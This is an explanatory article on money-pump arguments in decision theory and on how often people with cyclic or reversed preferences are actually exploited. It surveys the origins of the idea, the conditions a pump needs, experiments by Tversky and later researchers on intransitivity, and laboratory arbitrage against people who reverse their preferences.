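# How often agents with intransitive preferences are exploited in practice

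## What a money pump is and what would count as finding one

A money pump is a series of trades, each of which an agent accepts willingly, that returns the agent to the goods it started with but leaves it with less money. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. Whoever runs the series can in principle repeat it until the agent has no money left. The idea comes from decision theory, the part of philosophy and economics that studies how an agent's choices, beliefs and desires fit together. Philosophers have mostly used the money pump to argue that rational preferences do not run in a circle, because agents whose preferences do can be exploited in this way. How often such agents actually lose money like this is a separate, empirical question.

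An agent prefers A to B when it finds A more desirable or more worth choosing, which is roughly the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). Many economists mean only that the agent is disposed to pick A when both are available. With a bee, an observer has little to go on except what it tends to pick. Preferences are transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has a preference cycle, and is called intransitive or cyclic.

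It is easy to end up with cyclic preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a coffee drinker choosing between cups with one, two and three lumps of sugar. The drinker cannot taste a difference of a single lump and, when two cups taste the same, prefers the one with less sugar. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, and two to three. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and likes sweet coffee, so prefers three to one.

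### Mr. S. and the department head

The first money pump in print had the same structure. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. In their example, a "cynical department head" offers a Mr. S. a choice of three posts: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500, or assistant professor at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers full to associate professor because the extra prestige outweighs $500, and he prefers associate to assistant professor for the same reason. But he prefers assistant to full professor because the $1,000 difference in salary outweighs the prestige.

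The department head knows all this. He offers to let Mr. S. have the associate post instead of the assistant one, and Mr. S. pays him $25. He then offers the full professorship, and Mr. S. pays another $25 and starts to walk away. The department head calls him back, saying he has just realised that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor and that he can arrange that too, on a condition. The story ends before he names it. Later writers have elaborated on the story. In Gustafsson's version, a dean sells three contracts for $20 each. The term "money pump" also came later, and Gustafsson traces it to a 1965 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

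The bribery was an illustration for its inventors, whose main point was that a rational choice selects an option to which the chooser prefers no other. Mr. S. has no such option, because whichever post he takes, he would rather have a different one, even if nobody ever offers him a trade. The philosopher David Lewis argued similarly about the Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them all. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) quotes his remark that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around" and that one can always refuse to do business with them. In his view, vulnerability to the bets reveals contradictory opinions, whether or not it is risky. Unlike a prediction that cyclic agents will lose their money, this kind of argument doesn't depend on there being real exploiters.

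Transitivity also matters because it is one of the four axioms behind expected utility theory, along with completeness, independence and continuity. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) introduces the theory with a coin bet that pays £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails, worth an average of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3. Expected utility is the same sum with the pounds replaced by numbers for how much the agent wants each outcome. An agent is an expected utility maximiser if an observer can describe its choices as always picking the option with the highest expected utility. Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that capable systems will come to behave this way because systems that don't can be exploited, so it matters whether that exploitation happens in practice.

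### The pump with numbers

Suppose an agent holds C and $10. It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and it will pay $1 to swap what it holds for something it prefers.

| Trade | Agent gives | Agent receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | holds C | $10 |
| 1 | C and $1 | B | $9 |
| 2 | B and $1 | A | $8 |
| 3 | A and $1 | C | $7 |

After three trades the agent holds what it held before and is $3 poorer. Refusing every offer would have left it with C and $10, so the series of trades is dominated, meaning the agent could have done better whatever happened. Yet it never accepted a swap it disliked. A second round of trades leaves it with $4 and a third with $1. It spends its last dollar on B, and the pump stops after ten trades because the agent has no money left. The trader on the other side needs only an A and a B to begin with, and ends each round with an A, a B and another $3.

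An agent could avoid a money pump by refusing to pay anything to swap B for A, even though they prefer A. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming that if a rational agent strictly prefers A to B, they also prefer some slightly worse version of A to B, such as A minus a small payment. That seems right, but the assumption doesn't specify how small the payment may have to be. An actual person might prefer A by less than a cent, or by too little to justify the effort of swapping.

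### What must hold for the pump to run

Five things have to be true together.

1. The cycle is stable. The agent must still prefer C to A when the third offer arrives. Davidson and colleagues saw the difficulty in their own example: Mr. S. makes his choices at different times, and each might come from an orderly ranking that he held only for that moment. They would have withdrawn the charge of irrationality on learning that he had changed his mind after the first two. The goods have to stay the same in the agent's eyes as well. Levy discusses the philosopher John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to Rome. His reason is that staying at home looks cowardly when the alternative is a mountain. "Home instead of the Alps" and "home instead of Rome" are arguably two different options for Maurice, and then he has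 no cycle to exploit.

2. The agent acts on each preference separately. Gustafsson's term for this is myopic choice: the agent judges every trade as if it were the only one it would ever make. An agent that looks ahead or keeps to a plan can escape the simple pump, and Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On Money Pumps*, showed that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable.

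3. Somebody knows the cycle and can supply the goods. The department head had been told what Mr. S. preferred and had three posts to hand out. He also had no competitor, which may matter more than it seems. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, proved that in a competitive market no consumer takes part in a sequence of trades that strictly reduces what she owns, even when her preferences are of a non-standard kind that a monopolist could have exploited. Their theorem is about a model economy in which consumers' preferences are separable over time, so it does not rule out pumps in actual shops. It is a reason to expect them mainly where the seller has no rivals.

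4. Trading costs less than the fee. Suppose each swap in the example costs the exploiter 40 cents in time and paperwork. A $1 fee then yields 60 cents, a full lap yields $1.80, and the ten trades that empty the agent's pocket yield $6. An exploiter who had spent $20 finding the cycle would have been better off leaving the agent alone. Raising the fee helps only up to the point where the agent stops finding the swap worthwhile.

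5. The agent does not learn. This differs from stability, since an agent can keep its cyclic preferences and simply stop dealing with the person who profits from them. It can also mend the preferences. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, report that most people want their choices to be transitive, believe that they are, and are disturbed by evidence to the contrary. They quote an older observation, by Luce and Raiffa, that people who notice such an inconsistency are willing to realign their answers. An agent that takes two laps to notice has lost $6 in the example. One that notices during the first lap may lose a dollar or two.

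If any of the five conditions fails, an agent with cyclic preferences may never be pumped. A cycle is therefore poor evidence of a pump, and failing to find pumps does little to show that an agent's preferences contain no cycles.

### Four grades of evidence

The weakest evidence is a record of the agent choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A, when no one has traded against it. Even such a cycle is hard to establish, because people often answer differently when they face the same question twice, which researchers call stochastic choice. An agent that flipped a coin for each of the three pairs would look intransitive a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, therefore asked each question repeatedly and counted a person as preferring x to y only if they chose x more than half the time. A cycle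 in preferences defined that way is much better evidence than a cycle in three single answers, although a finite number of answers can still mislead.

A possible loss is the amount of money an exploiter could have taken, which a researcher calculates from the agent's recorded choices. If the agent above states that it would pay $1 for each swap, its possible loss is $3 a lap, and that figure can be accurate even if the agent still has its $10. Such calculations generally assume the conditions that are hardest to meet: an informed exploiter, negligible costs, and an agent that keeps behaving as it did when nobody was trying to take its money.

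In a single exploitation, someone actually takes the agent's money by leading it through one full round of trades, after which it has C and $7. This shows that the agent will act on its preferences when real money is at stake, but not whether it would do so again.

Repeated exploitation means that someone uses the same inconsistency against the same agent again and again, and only this is a money pump in the full sense. Whether exploitation can be repeated depends partly on how the trades are structured. *Money pumping* (Armstrong 2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes strong money pumps from weak ones. A strong pump returns both parties to exactly where they started, so the exploiter can begin again at once and continue until the money runs out or the preferences change. A weak pump returns the agent only to where it would have been had it never traded, and some lottery is resolved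 along the way, so the exploiter has to wait for a new set-up before collecting again. Cyclic preferences allow a strong pump, which makes repeated exploitation possible in theory. Whether anyone manages it with a particular agent depends on the five conditions, above all on learning.

### Losing money without a cycle

Repeated losses alone don't show that someone is being money-pumped. *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, another LessWrong discussion, began with a poster who had been looking for a genuine case for months and had come up with bank overdraft fees, Weight Watchers and the exploitation of addiction, none of which quite fitted. Other participants proposed casinos. But a gambler exchanges money for a chance of more money, and the trades don't form a cycle because the casino never takes the gamble back in return for something the gambler likes better. The gambler may be paying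 for excitement or may be wrong about the odds, and an agent with perfectly transitive preferences can do either.

There are more ordinary explanations too. The loser may have known less than the other side, and Gustafsson notes that losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. Or the loser may have misjudged their own future conduct. An earlier version of the theorem about competitive markets, in Yariv and Laibson's *Safety in Markets* (2004), allows for trading costs. In that version, sequences of trades with a sure loss are plausible only when agents have inaccurate beliefs about what they will do later. One participant in the LessWrong discussion described an acquaintance who would buy a games console, find that he could not pay the rent, sell the console for much less than he had paid, and do it again a few months later. This looks very much like a money pump,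 but bad budgeting would produce the same pattern, and the sales alone don't show which it was.

The opposite mistake is to explain away every money pump by saying that the victim enjoys trading and is buying that enjoyment at $1 a trade. Any victim could be described this way, so nothing would ever count as a money pump. Researchers can avoid both mistakes by recording what the agent chooses between A and B, B and C, and C and A before anyone charges for swaps, which establishes the cycle separately from the loss. Even then, the cycle may not have caused the loss. A cyclic agent that pays too much for C because the seller lied about its quality would have lost the same money with transitive preferences. A useful comparison is with an agent that has the same information and budget but no cycle. If that agent loses as much, the cycle did not cause the loss.

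## Tversky's gambles and the search for preference cycles in people

In 1954, the American mathematician Kenneth May looked for preference cycles by asking people to choose between hypothetical marriage partners. Each person compared each pair only once, so a cycle might have come from a mistake. In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky listed seven earlier studies of preference, including May's, and judged that none had detected a significant violation of transitivity. He thought the experimenters had lacked a theory of where to look for cycles, which an arbitrary set of options is unlikely to produce.

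### Five gambles and a rule

Tversky therefore started from a rule that produces cycles and built the options around it.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each step down the table gives up 25 cents of prize for one more chance in 24 of winning it. Participants saw the prize as a number but the odds only as the black part of a disc, so they could easily notice a difference of 25 cents but not one of a twenty-fourth of a disc. Tversky expected some of them to take the bigger prize when the odds looked about the same, and the better odds when the odds clearly differed. Someone who does this picks a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, but then picks e over a because those two discs look different. These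 choices form a cycle. This rule is called a lexicographic semiorder. The chooser ranks options by one feature, and turns to another when the difference in the first is too small to matter. The coffee drinker who couldn't taste a single lump of sugar uses the same rule.

In a preliminary session, 18 Harvard undergraduates chose between the gambles in each neighbouring pair, and between a and e, making each choice three times. Tversky kept the eight who mostly chose the bigger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and mostly chose e over a. They came back once a week for five weeks and faced all ten pairs four times a session, or 20 times in all. Filler gambles mixed in with the pairs made it harder to remember earlier answers. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for money.

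Participant 1 chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight participants showed a cycle in their majority choices, always in the direction Tversky had predicted, and the result was significant for five of them by his statistical test. In an interview afterwards, one participant described the rule almost exactly. When asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

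Tversky had picked these eight students because they already leaned towards the pattern. This was reasonable for testing whether reliable cycles exist at all, but six out of eight is not an estimate of how common they are. The effect was also sensitive to the gaps between the gambles. Among another 36 students, 13 met the screening criterion with these gambles, 8 with a set that had smaller gaps between the prizes, and 6 with a set that had double the gaps in the odds.

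Tversky didn't try to pump money out of his participants, and he doubted that they were irrational. He argued that shortcuts like theirs save effort and usually work well, assuming that "the world is not designed to take advantage of our approximation methods". Car showrooms arguably are designed to take advantage of them. In his example, a buyer who wants the basic model at $2,089 agrees to power steering because the extra cost seems negligible next to the price of the car. He then accepts a radio for $47 and power brakes for $64, and the price eventually reaches $2,593, at which point he would rather have the basic car. The dealer has profited from the cycle once, but to turn it into a money pump, the dealer would have to charge the buyer for going back to the basic model and then sell him the accessories again.

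### Noise, changing tastes and averages

A person with transitive preferences who has a one-in-five chance of answering any question wrongly will look intransitive in 16% of single rounds, where a round asks once about each pair of three options. If the person prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, a mistake only on A against C produces a cycle, with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8%. Mistakes on only the other two questions produce the opposite cycle, with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2%.

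Repetition helps because over 20 rounds the person's majority answers will almost always be the correct ones. Tversky's criterion, weak stochastic transitivity, therefore requires that someone who picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also picks A over C at least half the time. But the criterion treats all variation as error around one fixed ranking, and people's tastes may change from one occasion to the next.

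Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, illustrate the problem with a student, Jim. Three times a week, he offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places: the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C).

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak stochastic transitivity | Mixture of transitive rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
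| Jim's adviser | 67% | 67% | 33% | Fails | Passes |
| Bob's adviser | 90% | 90% | 70% | Passes | Fails |

Jim's adviser picks the place nearer to where she has been teaching, which makes her preferences look cyclic. On Mondays she ranks the places A, B, C; on Wednesdays, B, C, A; and on Fridays, C, A, B. Each ranking is transitive, and together they produce exactly the percentages in the table. A mixture model describes people like her, who have a transitive ranking on each occasion but not necessarily the same one every time.

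Bob's adviser can't be choosing this way. He picks B over A 10% of the time and C over B 10% of the time, so he must be ranking A above B and B above C on at least 80% of occasions. He should therefore choose A over C at least 80% of the time, but he does so only 70% of the time. In general, the mixture model requires that P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) is at most 1 for any three options in any order, a condition researchers call the triangle inequality.

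The difference matters for exploitation. The majority choices of Jim's adviser contain a cycle, but on any given day she has an ordinary ranking and will refuse the swap that would complete the cycle. An exploiter would have to wait for her to change classrooms.

Averaging over people causes a similar problem. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, describes a group in which a third rank the options X, Y, Z, a third Y, Z, X, and a third Z, X, Y. Nobody's preferences form a cycle, but two-thirds of the group prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. He also describes a group in which a third have a cycle, a third have the opposite cycle, and the rest rank X, Y, Z. Most of that group prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and X to Z, even though two-thirds of its members have intransitive preferences.

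### Cycles from regret

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, got their cycles from a different theory. They suspected that cycles lay behind preference reversals, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on another. According to regret theory, people compare what they get with what the rejected option would have given them, and a large difference counts for more than the sum of the smaller differences that make it up. The experimenters gave each participant a sealed envelope with a ticket numbered from 1 to 100, which decided the payoff of whichever gamble the participant had chosen. One set of gambles looked like this:

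| Ticket | 1–30 | 31–60 | 61–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £18 | £0 | £0 |
| B | £8 | £8 | £0 |
| C | £4 | £4 | £4 |

To see how a cycle can arise, suppose someone values £0, £4, £8 and £18 at 0, 10, 17 and 28, and feels each difference as its square. (These values are only an illustration.)

- Between A and B, A is ahead by 11 on 30 tickets and B is ahead by 17 on another 30, so the person picks B.
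- Between B and C, B is ahead by 7 on 60 tickets, which counts as 60 × 49 = 2,940. C is ahead by 10 on the other 40, which counts as 40 × 100 = 4,000, so the person picks C.
- Between A and C, A is ahead by 18 on 30 tickets, which counts as 30 × 324 = 9,720. C is ahead by 10 on 70 tickets, which counts as 7,000, so the person picks A.

With gambles of this structure, regret theory allows a person to prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C, but rules out the opposite cycle. Loomes and colleagues reasoned that random errors should produce cycles in both directions equally often, so an excess of cycles in the predicted direction would be evidence of real intransitivity.

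One experiment tested 200 people, each on five sets of three gambles. Most of the questions about a set were on the same sheet, and participants could go back and change their answers. Even so, 98 people cycled only in the predicted direction, 19 cycled only in the other direction, 11 cycled in both, and 72 never cycled.

Slips could have produced even this striking asymmetry. In the example of the person who errs one time in five, they made one direction four times as common as the other. Here, more than a third of the sets of answers ranked C above B and B above A, and a single slip on A against C turns that ranking into the predicted cycle. Getting the opposite cycle from the same ranking takes two slips. Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti reran the experiments in 1993 and found that transitive preferences plus errors could account for the choices. One weakness of their model, which Regenwetter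 and colleagues point out, is that it needed some error rates above 25%.

### Testing Tversky's gambles again

Regenwetter and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for intransitivity disappears when it is tested correctly. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had already shown in 1985 that Tversky's significance test used the wrong statistical distribution. With the correct one, only one of his participants significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues applied the mixture model to the same data. The choice frequencies of six of Tversky's eight participants violated the triangle inequality at least once, but again only one participant violated it significantly.

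They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students at the University of Illinois. Each student faced every pair 20 times in each of three sets of gambles. The first set was Tversky's, with prizes scaled up to 2007 dollars so that they ranged from $22.40 to $28. The second had cash prizes and equal expected values, which should make the choices harder, and the third had gift certificates for things like sandwiches and film rentals. Of the 54 results, one for each student in each set, two significantly violated the mixture model, both from the same student. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone could produce about that many.

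Passing this test is weaker evidence of transitivity than it sounds. A mix of transitive rankings could have produced the answers, but so might a mix of cyclic preferences, as Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge. Birnbaum's group in which two-thirds have cycles would pass. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's lottery task and reported that many individuals violated weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways. Whether one concludes that Tversky's gambles reveal cycles depends heavily on whether one believes that people's rankings of small gambles change from minute to minute.

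### Asking twice

Birnbaum measures noise by asking each question twice. If people err on a question with probability *e*, and their real preferences don't change, their two answers will differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). A question on which 32% of people change their answer therefore has an error rate of 20%. His "true and error" model estimates an error rate for each question, along with the share of people who really hold each of the eight possible patterns of preference over three options. Repeating the questions can help separate real cycles from noise because random errors rarely produce the same cycle twice. A transitive person with a 20% error rate on each of the three questions would give cyclic answers in 16% of single rounds, but would give the same cyclic answers in two consecutive rounds less than 2% of the time.

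By this standard, cycles looked very rare until recently. Birnbaum and Enrico Diecidue concluded in 2015 that very few people repeat the same intransitive pattern, and Birnbaum and Ulrich Schmidt had earlier put the burden of proof on anyone who thought that intransitive models described more than 5% of the population. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, took up that challenge with gambles that they had designed for the purpose. Each had three equally likely payoffs. The set that worked best was:

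- X: £15, £15 or £3
- Y: £10 whatever happens
- Z: £27, £5 or £5

A mathematical paradox from 1959 inspired Butler and Pogrebna's study. Gamble X pays more than gamble Y two times in three, Y pays more than gamble Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. Someone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, which is a cycle. Most of the cycles that Butler and Pogrebna found ran the other way, with people preferring Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z, as regret theory predicts.

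A hundred students at the University of Warwick answered questions about 11 such sets, in two rounds. On the set above, about 60% of them gave cyclic answers in each round, and 26 gave the same cycle both times. The average across the sets was 26.5%, excluding a control set where 6% of answers were cyclic. Random errors around transitive preferences could produce an average that high, since choosing by coin flip gives 25%. But the students who answered more consistently averaged 6.2 cycles out of a possible 20, compared with 4.6 for the less consistent students. If random errors caused the cycles, the more consistent students would be expected to have fewer.

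As with Tversky's gambles, small changes mattered a lot. Butler and Pogrebna made another version of their best set by roughly swapping the lowest payoffs of X and Z and raising Z's top prize to £30. Cyclic answers fell from 119 out of 200 to 42.

Birnbaum applied his model to these data and found convincing evidence of cycles in three of the 11 sets. He estimated that 51%, 34% and 38% of people truly had the regret-type cycle in those three sets, and 18% on average across all 11. His agreement with the original findings is somewhat more persuasive because he had been sceptical of earlier claims of intransitivity. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, welcomed the reanalysis as broadly supporting those findings. The 51% estimate deserves more caution than the others because it comes from one of two sets that the model fitted badly. Participants also ranked all three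 gambles between the two rounds, which may have changed some of their preferences.

### Response times

People take longer over close calls and make more mistakes on them, so if a cycle is due to noise, at least one of the choices in it should tend to be slow. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used this to separate preferences from noise without assuming any particular model of error. They accept that a person prefers x to y only if, for every time limit, the person chose x at least as often as y among the answers given within that limit. A cycle counts as genuine when every preference in it passes this test.

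They applied the method to two existing experiments on choices between lotteries. In one, 60 people made 960 choices each. In the other, 30 people made 200 relevant choices each while in a brain scanner. The method could establish all the preferences around a potential cycle in about 21% of cases in the larger experiment and 54% in the smaller one. Among those cases, the median participant's preferences were intransitive 19.7% of the time in the larger experiment and 9.1% in the smaller. These are shares of the potential cycles that the method could classify, so they don't mean that 20% or 9% of people are intransitive.

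One participant in the scanner chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, and the 38% chance of $425 over a 35% chance of $450 in 90%, but chose the 35% chance of $450 over the 41% chance of $400 in 60%. The participant went for better odds in the small steps and the bigger prize in the large one, which is the reverse of Tversky's pattern. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues classify this as a genuine cycle and say that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain such cases. That conclusion depends on close choices really being slower for each person and pair, and on having enough answers to estimate the frequencies. With 20 repetitions, 60% is 12 choices, and someone indifferent between the two lotteries would choose a particular one at least that often about a quarter of the time.

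### How common stable cycles are

Researchers still disagree about whether people have intransitive preferences. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026), which applies tests of transitivity to AI systems, states that transitivity has held in human choice under appropriate probabilistic models, and cites a recent study of moral judgement as a further example. Clintin Stober, a co-author, also worked on the 2011 replication of Tversky's experiment. By contrast, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues regard their results as conclusive evidence that some preferences are intransitive.

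Probably between one person in ten and one in five has a stable cycle over a given set of three gambles designed to produce one. The lower end is close to the raw rate in Butler and Pogrebna's data, where participants gave the same cyclic answers both times in 117 of 1,000 cases outside the control set. The upper end is close to Birnbaum's average of 18%. The rate may reach a third or a half for the most effective gambles, but it can also be close to zero, as on the control set, where only one person in a hundred repeated a cycle. With Tversky's gambles and no screening, one student in 18 had choices that the mixture model could not explain, though that test would miss many real cycles.

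These estimates come mostly from students choosing between small gambles, and they may not apply to choices about jobs, houses or groceries. The standard for calling a preference "stable" is also weaker than a money pump would require. Butler and Pogrebna's participants completed both rounds within five days. Tversky's eight participants continued for five weeks, but they had been selected because they showed the pattern in a screening test.

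None of these experimenters offered their participants a series of trades. They typically paid people by picking one of their choices at random and playing out the gamble chosen, so a participant with a cycle never had the chance to trade around it and pay at each step. They also didn't ask how much anyone would pay to swap one gamble for another, and without those amounts we can't calculate even how much a participant could have lost.

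## Laboratory trades against people who reverse their preferences

Some experimenters have traded against people who show preference reversals and kept the money they made. In a preference reversal, someone chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the bet they turned down. Reversals are easier to exploit than cycles among three gambles because the person has already named the prices.

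### Two bets and three trades

Much of the research uses this pair of bets, or something close to it:

| Bet | Chance of winning | If it wins | If it loses | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 35/36 | Gain $4 | Lose $1 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11/36 | Gain $16 | Lose $1.50 | $3.85 |

Researchers call the safer bet the "P bet", for probability, and the long shot the "$ bet". Many people pick the safer bet when asked which one they would rather play. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, many of the same people name a higher price for the long shot, perhaps $5 compared with $3 for the safer bet.

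Suppose someone with those prices has $7 and no bets.

| Trade | Person gives | Person receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | $7 |
| 1 | $5 | Long shot | $2 |
| 2 | Long shot | Safer bet | $2 |
| 3 | Safer bet | $3 | $5 |

The person is now $2 poorer, though nobody has played a bet. This is a form of arbitrage, profiting without risk from inconsistent prices or choices. A second round would leave the person with $3, too little to buy the long shot again, so the trades would stop.

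The first trade is the doubtful one because the person named $5 as a selling price, and people generally ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. If this person would pay only $3.50 for the long shot, the exploiter's profit falls to 50 cents.

### Students, gamblers and sceptical economists

The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic expected reversals because their earlier work suggested that people attend mostly to the odds when choosing and mostly to the prize when naming a price. Someone pricing the long shot starts from $16 and works down, but not far enough. In the first experiment in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), 173 male undergraduates made imaginary choices between bets like these and later named selling prices. Every time they had chosen the safer bet, 127 of them put a higher price on the long shot.

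Random mistakes can't explain this result. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried a model in which people have one true preference but sometimes make mistakes when choosing or pricing bets. To fit the data, the probability *q* of truly preferring the safer bet would have to satisfy *q*(1 − *q*) = 0.295, but *q*(1 − *q*) can't exceed 0.25.

A second experiment asked people for the most they would pay for each bet. The usual reversal, choosing the safer bet but pricing the long shot higher, fell from 42.5% of all answers to 27%. Selling prices for long shots had averaged $3.56 more than the bets were worth, but buying prices averaged 4 cents less, so an exploiter who sold people long shots at those buying prices would have lost money on average. Selling prices for the safer bets had averaged 7 cents below their value, so an exploiter who also bought safer bets at those prices would have made about 3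 cents a round overall. This comparison is crude because the two experiments used different bets and different people, and the averages include people who never reversed.

In the third experiment, 14 men played for points worth between 80 cents and $8 in total. They answered every question three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and only the final answers counted. Eleven still reversed their preferences at least once. Lichtenstein and Slovic's team interviewed 11 participants afterwards and pressed them to become consistent. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after the interviewer described a money pump, and two refused.

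Lichtenstein and Slovic also released an edited transcript of one interview. The participant had chosen the safer bet all three times, but had priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Lichtenstein talked him through the trades, offering 401 points for the safer bet, and finished 149 points ahead, though no points actually changed hands. The student remarked "I'm losing money" at the second trade. He agreed that his answers didn't fit together and said he might change something, but he wouldn't commit himself. He said that cutting his price for the long shot to 399 would be "just to make myself look rational", and he still thought he would be happier playing the safer bet. He kept his reversal, but he would have been hard to exploit repeatedly, since he saw what was happening before the first round was over.

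Lichtenstein and Slovic then took the experiment to the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas and reported the results in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972; published in a journal in 1973). Over ten weeks, 44 people, including seven casino dealers, completed 53 games with a professional dealer. They played with their own money, using chips worth 5, 10 or 25 cents, and their results ranged from a win of $83.50 to a loss of $82.75. With favourable bets, players chose the safer one 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they later put a higher price on the long shot. Players lost an average of $2.36 a game, but nobody had traded against their reversals, and the entrance fees they paid made the game break even at best.

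The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran their own experiments in 1979, hoping to discredit the psychologists' work as it applied to economics, but real incentives did not eliminate the reversals. According to Braga's *Preference Reversal* (2003), they paid one group a flat $7 and let another group play for real money. Among people who chose the safer bet, 56% reversed in the flat-pay group and 70% in the real-money group. Braga points out that, as a share of all choices, the usual reversals fell slightly, from 29% to 26%, because people playing for money chose the safer bet less often.

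People lost very little by reversing their preferences in experiments like these, because no one was exploiting them. Grether and Plott's participants sold a bet if a random offer met their price and otherwise played it. Suppose someone asks $5 for a long shot that is really worth $3 to them. They lose only if the offer, which can be anything up to $9.99, falls between those two figures. This happens about one time in five and costs them $1 on average, so their expected loss is about 20 cents, or roughly a cent given the 1-in-18 chance that this answer counts. An arbitrageur would take the full $2 every time. Glenn Harrison calculated in 1994 that inconsistency cost participants in his replication about 0.6 cents per decision. Braga objects that such figures are minimums. If the long shot were worth only $1 to the person, the expected loss in the example would be four times as high.

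### Whether a reversal is a cycle

A preference cycle can produce a reversal. Suppose someone prefers the safer bet to the long shot, the long shot to $4, and $4 to the safer bet. If they price both bets honestly, they will ask more than $4 for the long shot and less than $4 for the safer bet, even though they would choose the safer bet over the long shot.

Most reversals seem to have a cause other than intransitive preferences. In 1990, Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman had people choose between each bet and a sum of money, as well as between the two bets. In 620 reversals, the sum fell between the person's two prices. Braga reports that only 10% of these contained a cycle. In 66%, people preferred the cash to the long shot, although they had priced the long shot above that amount. In the rest, people underpriced the safer bet and sometimes also overpriced the long shot.

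Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, note that this method could miss cycles that a different sum of money would have revealed. They instead inferred what each bet was worth to a person from repeated choices between the bet and various sums. The usual reversals largely disappeared, and those that remained were few and small, although the same people reversed often when they named prices directly. People who lose money to experimenters through reversals therefore lose it mostly because they value bets differently when choosing than when naming prices, which can happen even if their choices are perfectly transitive.

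They can also pay it because of a random error. Someone who errs one time in five at each task will state prices that contradict their choice on 32% of pairs. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2013), in *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals*, found that stable preferences with random errors could explain people's answers when the experimenters actually played the bets out, but not when the bets were purely hypothetical. An experimenter who holds people to their recorded answers can profit from a random error as easily as from a settled inconsistency, but the error may not recur.

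### Four experiments that took money

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, searched 1,036 articles on preference reversals and related inconsistencies and found only four experiments that tested whether people lost money as a result.

In the earliest, Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, worked with six pairs of bets and participants who each had a $7 stake. Participants knew that the experimenter could make any transaction with them that their answers allowed, but nobody told them about the money pump. After they had answered all the questions, the experimenter went through one round of trades for every pair on which they had reversed. Everyone then did the whole thing again. Another group did the same tasks without the arbitrage. Braga gives these averages:

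| Average | Group with arbitrage | Group without arbitrage |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals per person, first run | 2.42 | 1.89 |
| Reversals per person, second run | 1.60 | 1.68 |
| Price gap, first run | $3.27 | $4.79 |
| Price gap, second run | $1.77 | $3.41 |

The price gap is the difference between the prices a person put on the two bets when they reversed, and it is the amount the experimenter takes. Multiplying the averages gives an estimated loss of about $7.90 per person in the first run and $2.80 in the second. The first figure is only a rough guide because it is larger than the original stake. Practice explains part of the improvement, because the gap also shrank by 29% in the group that faced no arbitrage, compared with 46% in the group that did.

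Arkes and colleagues describe these results differently, reporting that arbitrage cut the cost of each reversal by 39% but did not make reversals less common. They seem to be comparing the two groups over both runs combined, which does give 39%. But the arbitrage group began with more reversals, so the change from the first run to the second is a better measure of what people learned.

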